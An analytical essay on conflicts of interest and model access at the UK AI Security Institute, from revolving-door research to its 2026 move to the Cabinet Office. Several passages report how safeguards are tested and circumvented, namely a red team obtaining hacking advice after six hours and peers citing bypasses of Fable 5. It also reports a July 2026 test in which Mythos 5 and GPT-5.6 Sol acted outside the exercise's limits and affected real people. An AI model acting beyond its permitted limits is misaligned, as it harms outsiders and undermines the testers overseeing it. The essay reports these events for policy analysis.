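Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who co-founded AISI and chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by mid-2026 The Star reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion, so selling was expensive. The sale ended his financial conflict of interest, but a tester who hopes to work for Anthropic one day has no stake to sell that would end theirs.

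The *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* cover the jobs civil servants take after leaving government. Leavers may need approval for a new job, through a process that depends on their rank, and the rules apply to senior civil servants for two years after their last day of pay. Since October 2025 the Civil Service Commission has advised on applications from the most senior officials and from ministers' special advisers (*Advising on exits*, 2026). It also audits how departments handle applications from more junior staff. The Commission, which helped AISI hire quickly, therefore also oversees the jobs AISI's leaders take after they leave. In November 2026 it published a review of the rules for senior staff that recommended ways to modernise them.

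The main public dispute of 2026 about such a conflict concerned Matt Clifford and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which he chaired. Clifford had also advised the prime minister on AI and written the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. ARIA is not part of AISI and does not test AI models for the government.

According to a letter from the science minister to the Commons science committee (McDonald, 2026), officials learned on 31 July that Clifford intended to take a role at Anthropic. They assessed the conflict of interest under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies, and in August the department's top civil servant agreed to safeguards. Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and nobody was to use information from ARIA to the company's advantage.

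The job became public on 2 September. Two days later the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, sent the AI minister the letter calling the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest". On 6 September Clifford decided to resign from ARIA, saying he did not want the new job to distract from its work. Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, points out that The Guardian described him as forced out under pressure from senior MPs, and that the same facts fit both his account and the newspaper's. Onwurah responded that questions remained, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

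Clifford was to stay until 6 November while the department looked for a successor, and the terms became stricter. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic during that time and had to report to the department every fortnight on its use of the safeguards. McDonald expressed confidence in these measures but asked officials to find ways to strengthen the department's process.

Officials had more than a month to consider the conflict and thought recusal would deal with it, but the arrangement lasted less than a week once it was public. Nothing in the letter suggests that Clifford misused his position. The problem was that the department responsible for ARIA had privately misjudged what the public would accept.

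Recusal would work even less well at AISI. ARIA funds many kinds of science and can manage for two months without a new Anthropic partnership. AISI tests the models of a handful of developers, so a leader who had to avoid one of them could no longer do much of the job.

### Do officials go easy on future employers?

Researchers have tested two rival ideas about officials who expect to work in industry. One, which economists call rent seeking or a quid pro quo, is that they go easy on firms that might hire them. The other, the "human capital" hypothesis, is that they work harder, because tough and skilful enforcement shows employers what they can do. A variant, "regulatory schooling", holds that officials learn complicated rules in government and later sell that knowledge to industry, which tempts them to make the rules too complicated rather than too lax.

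The strongest evidence of leniency comes from the US patent office. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied just over a million patent applications decided between 2001 and 2016. They linked each application to its examiner and to the firm that filed it, usually a law firm acting for an inventor, then traced which examiners later joined such firms. The office assigns applications within each specialist unit more or less at random, so examiners could not pick easy cases from firms they liked.

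Overall, 63% of applications led to a patent. The chance was 8.5 percentage points higher if the firm later hired the examiner, after allowing for how generous each examiner generally was and how often each firm succeeded. In looser comparisons, the difference was as high as 11.9 points.

An examiner who admires a firm's work might approve its applications and want to join it without doing it any favours. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore looked for patterns that admiration would not produce. Examiners who later left were also more generous, by about 5 points, to other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, as though keeping several options open. The favour to future employers averaged 7.4 points in years of weak private job growth and 16 points in years of strong growth. Departing examiners approved more applications from firms near their old universities, where they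 were more likely to find work, but examiners who stayed at the office did not.

These decisions affected patent quality. Patents that examiners granted to future employers later received 21–27% fewer citations from other patents, a common measure of an invention's importance. But overall, patents granted by examiners who later left received 6–9% more citations than their colleagues' patents, so these examiners seem to have been fairly good at their jobs except when their own job prospects were involved.

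Tabakovic and Wollmann warn against concluding that governments should restrict later employment. A ban could deter talented people from becoming examiners, and the hope of a better job may make them work harder. They add that the pattern doesn't require a corrupt agreement.

There is contrary evidence from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) compared the later careers of 336 SEC lawyers with how aggressively they had pursued 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. The evidence as a whole supported the human capital hypothesis, that lawyers pursue cases aggressively to show future employers their skill. There were also some signs of rent seeking, in which lawyers pursue cases less aggressively to win favour with those employers.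 In early results summarised in Treasury & Risk's *SEC's Revolving Door Poses No Great Problem* (2012), lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC had been more likely to refer cases for criminal prosecution or to name chief executives as defendants.

This study covers only cases that reached court, so a lawyer who quietly dropped an investigation would not appear in the data. Michael Smallberg, who had investigated contacts between current and former SEC staff, objected in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC* that many of those contacts came long before litigation. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

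*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for American banking regulators to track their job moves from 1988 to 2013. It compared these moves with the number of severe enforcement actions, such as orders to stop unsafe practices, in each state and year. If supervisors were lenient to win jobs at banks, fewer should have left for banks when enforcement was strict.

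Slightly more people left the regulators when enforcement was strict, and far more joined. The link between enforcement and arrivals was about six times as strong as the link with departures. This fits regulatory schooling better than a quid pro quo. But Lucca and colleagues call their test "admittedly naïve", because it compares totals and cannot show whether a supervisor went easy on one bank. Strict enforcement also tends to follow trouble in the banks, which itself affects the job market.

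Their figures on retention are more relevant to AISI. About 88% of people who became banking regulators in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. The median stay was six years, but staff with advanced degrees left about two years earlier than others. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports the researchers' warning that limits on moving between banks and regulators could make it even harder to attract and keep such people.

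The three studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they make different comparisons. The patent study tests whether the same official treats a future employer better than other firms. The SEC study tests whether officials who leave for industry were tougher in general, and the banking study has no data on individual decisions. An official could work hard to build a reputation and still make an exception for one firm, which is roughly what the patent examiners did.

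The skills that employers want may also explain part of the difference. A firm that defends companies in court can judge an SEC lawyer's skill from their toughest cases, while a patent firm gains little from seeing an examiner reject its applications. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) likewise finds that the revolving door is more desirable at some agencies than at others.

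### From patents to AI models

AISI cannot grant or refuse a licence, so its testers have no single decision they could trade with a company. But they do choose which tests to run, how long to keep trying and how to word the result. The Star reports that AISI's red team, which attacks models to find weaknesses, took about six hours to get past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking advice. If the team had stopped after five hours, it would not have got past them, and an outsider would have had trouble telling whether it had been lenient or unlucky.

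Credit rating analysts are a closer comparison than patent examiners, because they too publish judgements but cannot license anyone. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite research showing that analysts gave companies they later joined ratings roughly a tenth of a standard deviation higher. A second study found a similar bias, although those analysts were more accurate overall. Rating analysts work for private agencies, so these results may not apply to government, but they suggest that favouritism can occur without regulatory power and that it can be fairly small.

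Developers have good reasons to hire people who break their models. A tester who finds a serious weakness and reports it privately helps the company and shows skill, as the human capital hypothesis predicts. But Laffont and Tirole's theory implies that leniency is most likely when a finding would cost the developer a lot, so a long list of weaknesses that AISI found and developers fixed would not rule out leniency.

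The problem could be worse at AISI than at the patent office. When Tabakovic and Wollmann revised their paper in 2024, patent examiners earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000 after two years, and patent lawyers started at up to $160,000. The pay gap between AISI and developers is many times larger. The patent results were also strongest when firms were hiring, and AI companies have been hiring eagerly. Almost any leading developer could be a tester's next employer, so a tester might be slightly lenient towards all of them, and comparing developers with each other would not reveal that bias.

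AISI's testers, however, work in teams, whereas patent examiners mostly decided alone and had busy supervisors who tended to approve whatever they submitted. AISI could have a second team repeat part of an important test, and keep anybody who is discussing a job with a developer away from that developer's models. The examiners' generosity to neighbouring firms suggests that the second rule would miss people who are only hoping for an offer. But both rules would deter fewer recruits than a long ban on working in industry, which would be especially hard on people with two-year appointments.

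## The UK institute inside the technology department, 2023 to July 2026

AISI's first three years are the best example for people who oppose insulating AI safety bodies. The institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which also promoted investment in AI. In April 2026, the institute received a model that no other government body outside the United States was allowed to test.

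### A taskforce with two purposes

AISI began as a taskforce the government announced in April 2023. New Statesman reported that the first announcement emphasised building AI models more than safety. By June, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was describing the taskforce as a £100 million team for safety research.

In between, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), they first discussed opportunities for the British economy, then Sunak surprised the visitors by turning to the risks. All three agreed to let the taskforce test their latest models before release, which no company had promised any other government. Sunak made the promise public in June, as Morrison reported in *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*.

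In November 2023, at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety, Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent institute. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* gave it a remit ranging from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI, and included statements of support from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that DSIT's first priority was to use science and technology to grow the economy (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2026). She was proud of five new AI growth zones, which she said had created 15,000 jobs. TIME pointed out that the government had a reason not to antagonise AI companies, because ministers were counting on an industry that those companies could expand or withdraw.

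However, the first promise of access came in response to a prime minister's personal request, before AISI existed. This is good evidence that attention from the top of government helps secure access. It is weaker evidence for housing a safety institute in a growth department, although the executives may well have hoped that their cooperation would be good for business.

### What early access meant

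The companies had promised "early or priority access", and officials had to work out what that meant. TIME reports that they asked for the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which would have let them examine the models more deeply than they could by chatting with them. The companies refused to hand over the weights, their most valuable property, partly because other governments would then have asked for them too. Officials dropped the request once they realised they could run their tests through a chat interface. They also concluded that staying on good terms with the companies mattered more than pressing them and risking the access they had.

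Another dispute, over AISI testing models on the companies' own computers, ended in compromise. Company staff could watch these tests, and some researchers feared that the staff might then adjust the models to pass. The companies agreed not to log the tests or make individual testers identify themselves.

These negotiations offer evidence for both sides of the argument about closeness. Goodwill helped produce a useful safeguard, but officials also became reluctant to ask for more, as critics of closeness would predict. An insulated institute without legal powers would probably have been refused the weights too.

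AISI was slow to gain access to companies' models. In spring 2024 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, summarised a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared models with AISI before release, and that only Google DeepMind had. Anthropic had launched Claude 3 without giving AISI time to test it. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta argued that an American company should only have to follow American rules, and people at other companies worried about leaked secrets and delayed launches.

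It is unclear whether the companies broke a promise, because nobody published the text of an agreement. One of the newsletter's writers thought they had probably broken the spirit of an informal agreement. The AI Security Institute said that year that it had seen "real engagement" from leading companies and would share more in due course. None of the companies' reported objections concerned the institute's place in government.

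### A record with gaps

Outsiders have to piece together which models the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested. In January 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their latest models as Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the government that it did not give "a running commentary" on models because of commercial and security sensitivities. AISI similarly says it withholds some results because they often contain sensitive material.

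Security is a good reason to keep methods and results private, but a weaker one for hiding the models' names. Commercial secrecy matters most before a launch, and this question was about models already public. The government's silence also protects any developer that refused to take part, which weakens the disclosure pressure that Grossman and Milgrom described.

The government has not followed this policy consistently. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords, without being asked, that AISI had tested two new Anthropic models before release, according to the Hansard record of the debate, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

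| Model | When AISI had it | What remained undisclosed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | Before release | The test itself, until January 2025 | TIME |
| Claude 3 (Anthropic, 2024) | Not before release | Whether AISI tested it later | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) and o1 (OpenAI), 2024 | Before release | What, if anything, the companies changed as a result | TIME |
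| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google, March 2025) | After release | AISI's involvement, until August 2025 | TIME |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, 2025) | Before release | How the weaknesses that AISI found worked | CEPA |
| Gemini 3 (Google, 2025) | Before release | Whether four other developers gave similar access | Narayan |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April 2026) | Within six days of its announcement, and probably earlier | The date on which access began | AI Security Institute |
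| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026) | Before release | The government's view of what AISI found | Hansard |

Google's record is the most useful for judging the effect of closeness. Google DeepMind is based in London and was the first company known to give AISI a model early. Yet Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public before sharing it with AISI, and took more than a month to publish detailed safety results. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported that 60 parliamentarians signed a letter of protest. Google, which had earlier called the release "experimental", told TIME that it was keeping its public commitments and that its safety checks included testing by AISI.

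Later that year AISI received Gemini 3 before launch. AISI was in the same department and had no legal power to demand models on both occasions, so neither fact can explain why Google behaved differently. Commercial pressure to release quickly may explain the first decision. Public criticism may have influenced the second, but nobody has shown that it did.

AISI's biggest success in getting access to a model was with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but kept it from the public, fearing it could find and exploit flaws in computer networks. The Star reported that AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement.

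The AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete a year earlier. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company.

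These results show that AISI could test an important model quickly and publish useful findings. Anthropic had already said the model was dangerous, so the results do not show whether AISI would publish a finding that a developer wanted to hide.

How deep AISI's access went is less clear. The Star reported that AISI's researchers do not receive information about how leading models are trained, while AISI says it has "privileged access" to companies' approaches to development. Both could be true if companies describe their general methods but withhold the details. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, which is mainly about a later dispute, reports that AISI's testers had also worked with early versions of Anthropic's safeguards and with data from its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. AISI therefore seems to have had more access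 to companies' safeguards than to their training methods.

### Agreements that combined testing with growth

From February 2025, DSIT signed agreements that each covered both safety research and economic cooperation. These agreements are the most direct evidence for the claim that industrial strategy brings a safety institute closer to developers.

The first was the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). Anthropic and DSIT agreed to explore AI for public services, scientific research and start-ups, to secure the supply chain for advanced AI, and to continue Anthropic's research with AISI. DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, and Anthropic said this work built on the memorandum.

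OpenAI followed in July. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) sets out joint plans to look for uses of AI across government and business, and to explore a role for OpenAI in the AI growth zones. The joint work "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI. OpenAI (2025) announced the agreement as a partnership "to deliver AI-driven growth".

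Tech Policy Press published a criticism of the OpenAI agreement, which argued that a company that supplies the government with information about AI risks can steer officials towards speculative dangers and away from present harms, such as AI's effect on the climate. A developer could influence AISI in this way without asking it to soften its test results.

The Google DeepMind agreement of December 2025 linked model access and economic growth most closely. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company said it would explore a version of its Gemini model for government departments, support automated laboratories in Britain, and give British scientists priority access to its research tools. It also agreed to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". The agreement lasts three years. AISI made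 a separate agreement with the company for joint research and publications. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes this separate agreement as an important part of DSIT's wider partnership with the company.

AISI could also reach an agreement without a growth package. In May 2026 its *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* announced joint research on testing methods, safeguards, and how chatbots respond to people in sensitive situations. The announcement mentions no investment or public contracts, but it also contains no commitment to provide access to particular models.

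The growth deals did not start AISI's access to models, though they may have made it more secure. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave AISI a model before its release, months before either signed a growth deal with DSIT. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, the month before its own agreement. Companies may, however, have cooperated earlier in the hope of such deals.

None of the three memoranda is legally binding, and only the one with Google DeepMind includes a promise of access to models. All three contain wording meant to keep them separate from decisions about government contracts. But the minister responsible for AISI was also responsible for making these partnerships succeed, which an embarrassing test result could have made harder.

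People who worked on AISI explain its access differently. *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reports that officials thought developers came forward because AISI was "world leading". Herbie Bradley, who helped set it up, told CEPA that its success came from early political will, freedom to operate, funding and talented staff. Both accounts flatter AISI, but neither credits DSIT's work on investment, and the freedom to operate that Bradley cites is a kind of insulation.

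### The change of name

Ministers announced the Anthropic agreement on 14 February 2025, along with AISI's new name, the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would study serious security risks, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would start a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Meyer's (2025) headline, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, paired the two announcements, as critics of closeness might.

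Peter Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, gave the government's reasons for the change in a letter to the Commons science committee. He wrote that it matched what the public expected of such an institute, that other DSIT programmes already dealt with bias, and that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly been growing. He also wrote that danger might come from AI models themselves as well as from their misuse, so the government had not officially dropped its concern about losing control of AI. On the same day, Kyle (2025) told the Commons that the new name reflected the priorities AISI had always had.

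The founding announcement had explicitly included bias and misinformation, so the government did narrow the remit. But Kyle was largely right about AISI's practice. TIME reported that the early tests were about biological, chemical and cyber attacks and models escaping human control. AISI also kept some of its work on social effects after the change. According to The Star, a study AISI published in 2025 found that chatbots can change people's political opinions.

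AISI's change of focus looks more like political control than capture by developers. A minister decided which risks the institute would study and instructed it to take a leading role in testing both open and closed models. Developers would have had most to gain from ending the tests that could delay a launch, but AISI kept those tests and dropped a subject less likely to stop a release. The growth agenda may still have influenced the minister's decision, since according to the press release a "revitalised" institute would increase public confidence in AI and encourage people to use it.

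### What the findings changed

The evidence of AISI's influence is strongest for AI companies' products. CEPA reports that AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped people develop biological weapons, and that all were fixed before release. A Google policy fellow wrote the article, but had no obvious reason to flatter OpenAI. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both reported in 2025 that they were working with AISI and its American counterpart to strengthen their safeguards. eWeek reports that AISI's findings led Anthropic to change its defences.

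In January 2025 TIME judged that AISI had not yet proved it could use its tests to make AI safer. These later fixes are a reasonable answer to that criticism, although most accounts of them come from AISI and the developers, who both benefit from appearing to cooperate successfully. Companies could also make these fixes without giving up a product. No developer appears to have said publicly that it delayed or cancelled a launch because of AISI.

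The Lords debated this limit on 16 June 2026. They discussed Anthropic's models Fable 5, which was meant for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners. A peer said that AISI had found ways around the models' safeguards before launch, including some that could expose dangerous information, and that Anthropic had launched them anyway. The peer asked for a law that would let AISI delay or prevent a launch.

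According to Hansard, the minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models but neither accepted nor disputed this account of its findings. The minister said the government had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators on protecting themselves. The minister did not promise a veto, on the grounds that existing regulators best understood the risks in their own sectors. Another peer asked whether Anthropic was fixing a known way around the safeguards. The minister replied that AISI focused on its "great relationships with frontier developers" so that it could test models and give feedback.

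This exchange does not prove that Anthropic ignored AISI. AISI has found serious gaps in every leading model it has tested, so a ban on releasing any model with a known weakness would have stopped them all. Nobody in the debate said how serious the weaknesses were or whether Anthropic had fixed them by launch, and the Lords needed to know both to judge the company's decision.

Four days earlier, the American government had issued an export control directive in response to a report by Amazon researchers of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. By the time of the Lords debate, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable worldwide. AISI had no legal power to act on its own findings in this way. But a government with such a power can also overreact. Anthropic later said that many less capable models could identify the same software flaws that, according to Amazon's report, Fable 5 had found.

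AISI's influence on policy was uneven. It published guidance with the National Cyber Security Centre on preparing for attacks that use advanced AI, and foreign governments took an interest in its methods. The Star reports that Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, met Australian leaders in 2025 and that Australia opened its own institute the next year. The UK government elected in 2024 had promised to regulate the most advanced AI, but *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) found that it had not yet done so.

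When asked for a veto, the minister in the Lords offered AISI's tests and sector regulators instead, which fits the critics' fear that voluntary testing will replace law. A financial regulator can act on how a bank uses a model, but it does not decide whether a developer may launch one. Foreign policy may be a simpler explanation for the delay in legislation. According to TIME, there were reports in February 2025 that Britain had put off its AI legislation to align itself with the Trump administration. A more independent AISI could not have changed that policy by itself.

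## The UK institute after its move to the Cabinet Office

In July 2026 Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office. AISI left a department whose first priority was economic growth, but it gained no new legal powers. Comparing its model access before and after the move is therefore one of the few available tests of whether a safety institute gets access because its department also handles industrial strategy. The test is messy because AISI also got a new director that summer, and the American government was tightening its control over who could use the newest American models.

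### What moved, and what moved with it

Ministers divided DSIT's work among three departments, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July. Science and innovation went to the business department, which became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). Digital services went to the culture department, and AISI went to the Cabinet Office. The Sovereign AI Unit, which invests public money in British AI companies, joined BIST, so the unit and AISI are no longer in the same department.

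Responsibility for AI strategy and for spreading the use of AI in the public sector moved to the Cabinet Office along with AISI. The fact sheet gives wider use of AI in the public sector as the reason for all three transfers. It does not present the move as a way to make AISI more independent. Burnham also created an AI Taskforce in a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The taskforce's job is to run the government's overall AI strategy and to pursue "growth, prosperity and public sector transformation".

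In the same reorganisation, the Investment Security Unit, which screens business deals for national security risks, moved the opposite way, from the Cabinet Office to BIST. The government was therefore probably not trying to keep security work separate from business promotion.

Kanishka Narayan, previously AI minister at DSIT, now also holds that post in both the Cabinet Office and BIST, so an awkward finding about a developer could still upset the plans of the minister responsible for AISI. The move put some distance between AISI and the officials who invest in AI companies, but it left AISI's ties to developers unchanged and brought AISI closer to the prime minister.

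The Institute for Government, a London think tank, called the whole reorganisation a mistake. Dunlop argues in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that DSIT could consider AI as a whole, alongside other new technologies and the government's digital strategy. The AI minister now has responsibilities in two departments, and neither includes the Government Digital Service, where the government's own team builds AI tools. Dunlop doubts that centralising AI will speed up its use in public services, because the digital service struggled to change government when it was in the Cabinet Office. Reorganisations also take staff time and can cost hundreds of millions of pounds.

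Dunlop's argument is about coordination and doesn't address AISI's independence, but it identifies a drawback of insulation that people on both sides of the debate tend to leave out. When a body is moved away from a conflict of interest, its leaders have to attend to the move for some months.

### Which models AISI received

The government does not routinely say which models AISI tests, so outsiders cannot count the tests before and after July. The models below are those whose treatment became public.

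| Model | Date in 2026 | AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | By June, before the move | Before release |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) and GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Late July, around the time of the move | Tests with cyber safeguards switched off |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1 September | None before release |
| Astra (OpenAI) | Early September | Tests in the week of release |
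| Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | Described by AISI in December | Before release |

The July tests show that AISI still had deep access in the days after the announcement. Mythos 5 made 43 attempts at an AISI hacking exercise, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into models for general release were off. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that AISI ran the same exercise on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its security staff noticed a problem on 28 July. That was six days after the fact sheet came out, so AISI had probably arranged its access while it was still part of DSIT.

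Both models had sometimes acted outside the limits of the exercise, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI published a report on 4 August that was awkward for both companies and for AISI itself. This is only mild evidence that it will publish unwelcome findings, because an incident that affects outsiders is hard to keep quiet.

Four weeks later, on 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only. The following week the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received the model for testing. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, describes this as the first time Anthropic had bypassed AISI. Anthropic had already done so with Claude 3 in 2024, but bypassing AISI on Mythos 5.1 was still a sharp reversal, since AISI had privileged access to the first Mythos model in April.

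### Why Anthropic held back

Within six weeks of AISI leaving DSIT, a leading developer had stopped sharing its best model. This is roughly what one would expect if AISI had got its models because it sat in a growth department, but none of the people involved gave that explanation.

Anthropic announced that the model was available only to a set of American organisations, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to others in the US and abroad. Jones reports that one of the two access schemes, for work in the life sciences, was developed in partnership with the US government. The Cabinet Office gave no reason in its reply. It said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic".

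Press reports suggest that British officials were less calm in private. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, describes fears of growing protectionism among American developers. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports a fear that in future only Washington would review the most advanced models.

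Politico gave a fuller explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the story the next day. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have Anthropic's model. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

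A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to Mythos and Fable, which Hansard records, unless American testers had gone first. The reports also disagree about how many models Anthropic declined to submit. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts two within a month, while Stan names only Mythos 5.1.

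The American explanation fits the dates better than the British reorganisation does. The US government restricted exports of Anthropic's models in June. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 July, four days before the fact sheet, that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The policy that would keep Mythos 5.1 from AISI was therefore taking shape while AISI was still in DSIT.

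OpenAI's behaviour is also hard to explain by AISI's move to the Cabinet Office. AISI tested Astra, then OpenAI's most advanced model, in the same week that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without AISI testing it. If leaving DSIT, the growth department, had made developers in general trust AISI less, OpenAI would probably have withheld Astra too. Anthropic's 2025 growth agreement with DSIT did not protect AISI's access either.

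July's testing incident is another possible cause. AISI had just lost control of a test involving one of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic might reasonably have wanted better precautions before handing over a more capable one. But no source connects the two events, and the incident did not stop the tests of Astra, although it also involved an OpenAI model. Anthropic and AISI published separate reports on the incident on the same day, 23 October, which suggests they were still on working terms.

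### How access came back

The events of October are the best evidence about the cause. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn its request, so American developers could again give AISI early access without displeasing their own government (carried by The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Narayan confirmed the next day that AISI would keep testing the most powerful models before release.

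AISI's place in government was the same in October as in September. What had changed was American policy.

Developers seem to have shared models with AISI again. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December, AISI describes testing a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. On 3 December a Foreign Office minister told the Commons that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment", according to UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). The next day Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland told MPs that the company greatly valued its work with AISI (White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). A company would write that in almost any circumstances, so the test of Mythos 5.2 is much stronger evidence. These statements don't establish whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1, or whether its access to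 models is now as early and as deep as it was in the spring.

Politicians appear to have won the access back. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that the Telegraph said Narayan had lobbied for the change, and that Narayan said Britain had worked closely with the US. Narayan also credited a recent summit, hosted by King Charles, that had brought ministers and technology executives together. This supports part of the case against insulation, because a testing body without allies in government would have had nobody to lobby for it in Washington.

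It offers less support for keeping AISI in a growth department. Narayan could have lobbied from DSIT, where he held the same brief, or on behalf of an arm's-length body. His industrial role at BIST may have helped, but no source shows which of his two jobs, if either, mattered to the Americans.

When asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". For about six weeks in 2026 the US government decided who had access, whereas most of the argument about insulation assumes that developers decide who sees their models. Putting the institute in a different British department could not have prevented the US government from doing this. A British law might not have either, because Anthropic would then have had to choose between a British legal duty and a request from the White House.

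### New leaders with two jobs

AISI's leadership changed around the time of the move, and several of the people involved also work on the government's wider AI strategy. De Zoete became director in August. That month, Oliver Ilott, AISI's founding director, took charge of the new AI Taskforce, as Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported.

Jade Leung's roles show most clearly how safety and growth still overlap. Until the end of September she had two full-time roles, as AISI's chief technology officer and as the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office said she was stepping back because of personal circumstances. She then became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. In his tribute, Narayan thanked her both for building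 AISI and for establishing the AI growth zones.

This arrangement is close to ideal for AISI's influence. The Taskforce sets the government's AI strategy, its head once ran AISI, and its security adviser is AISI's vice-chair. If a test finds something alarming, the people who need to know already know the testers and understand their methods. An institute outside government could not easily form such ties.

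The same overlap makes it hard to call AISI insulated from the promotion of AI. Leung had worked on both growth and safety before she joined the Taskforce, and nothing suggests that she softened a finding as a result. But an adviser who has helped bring data centres to Britain has reasons to want good relations with the companies that might use them, and in her new post she still works for a body with a growth aim.

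It is unclear how much of this influence came from the move. Leung was already advising the prime minister while she was AISI's chief technology officer, and the growth zones that Narayan mentioned date from before July. AISI therefore had direct access to No. 10 while it was still in DSIT. The move made that access official, and the access may last longer now that it depends less on one person.

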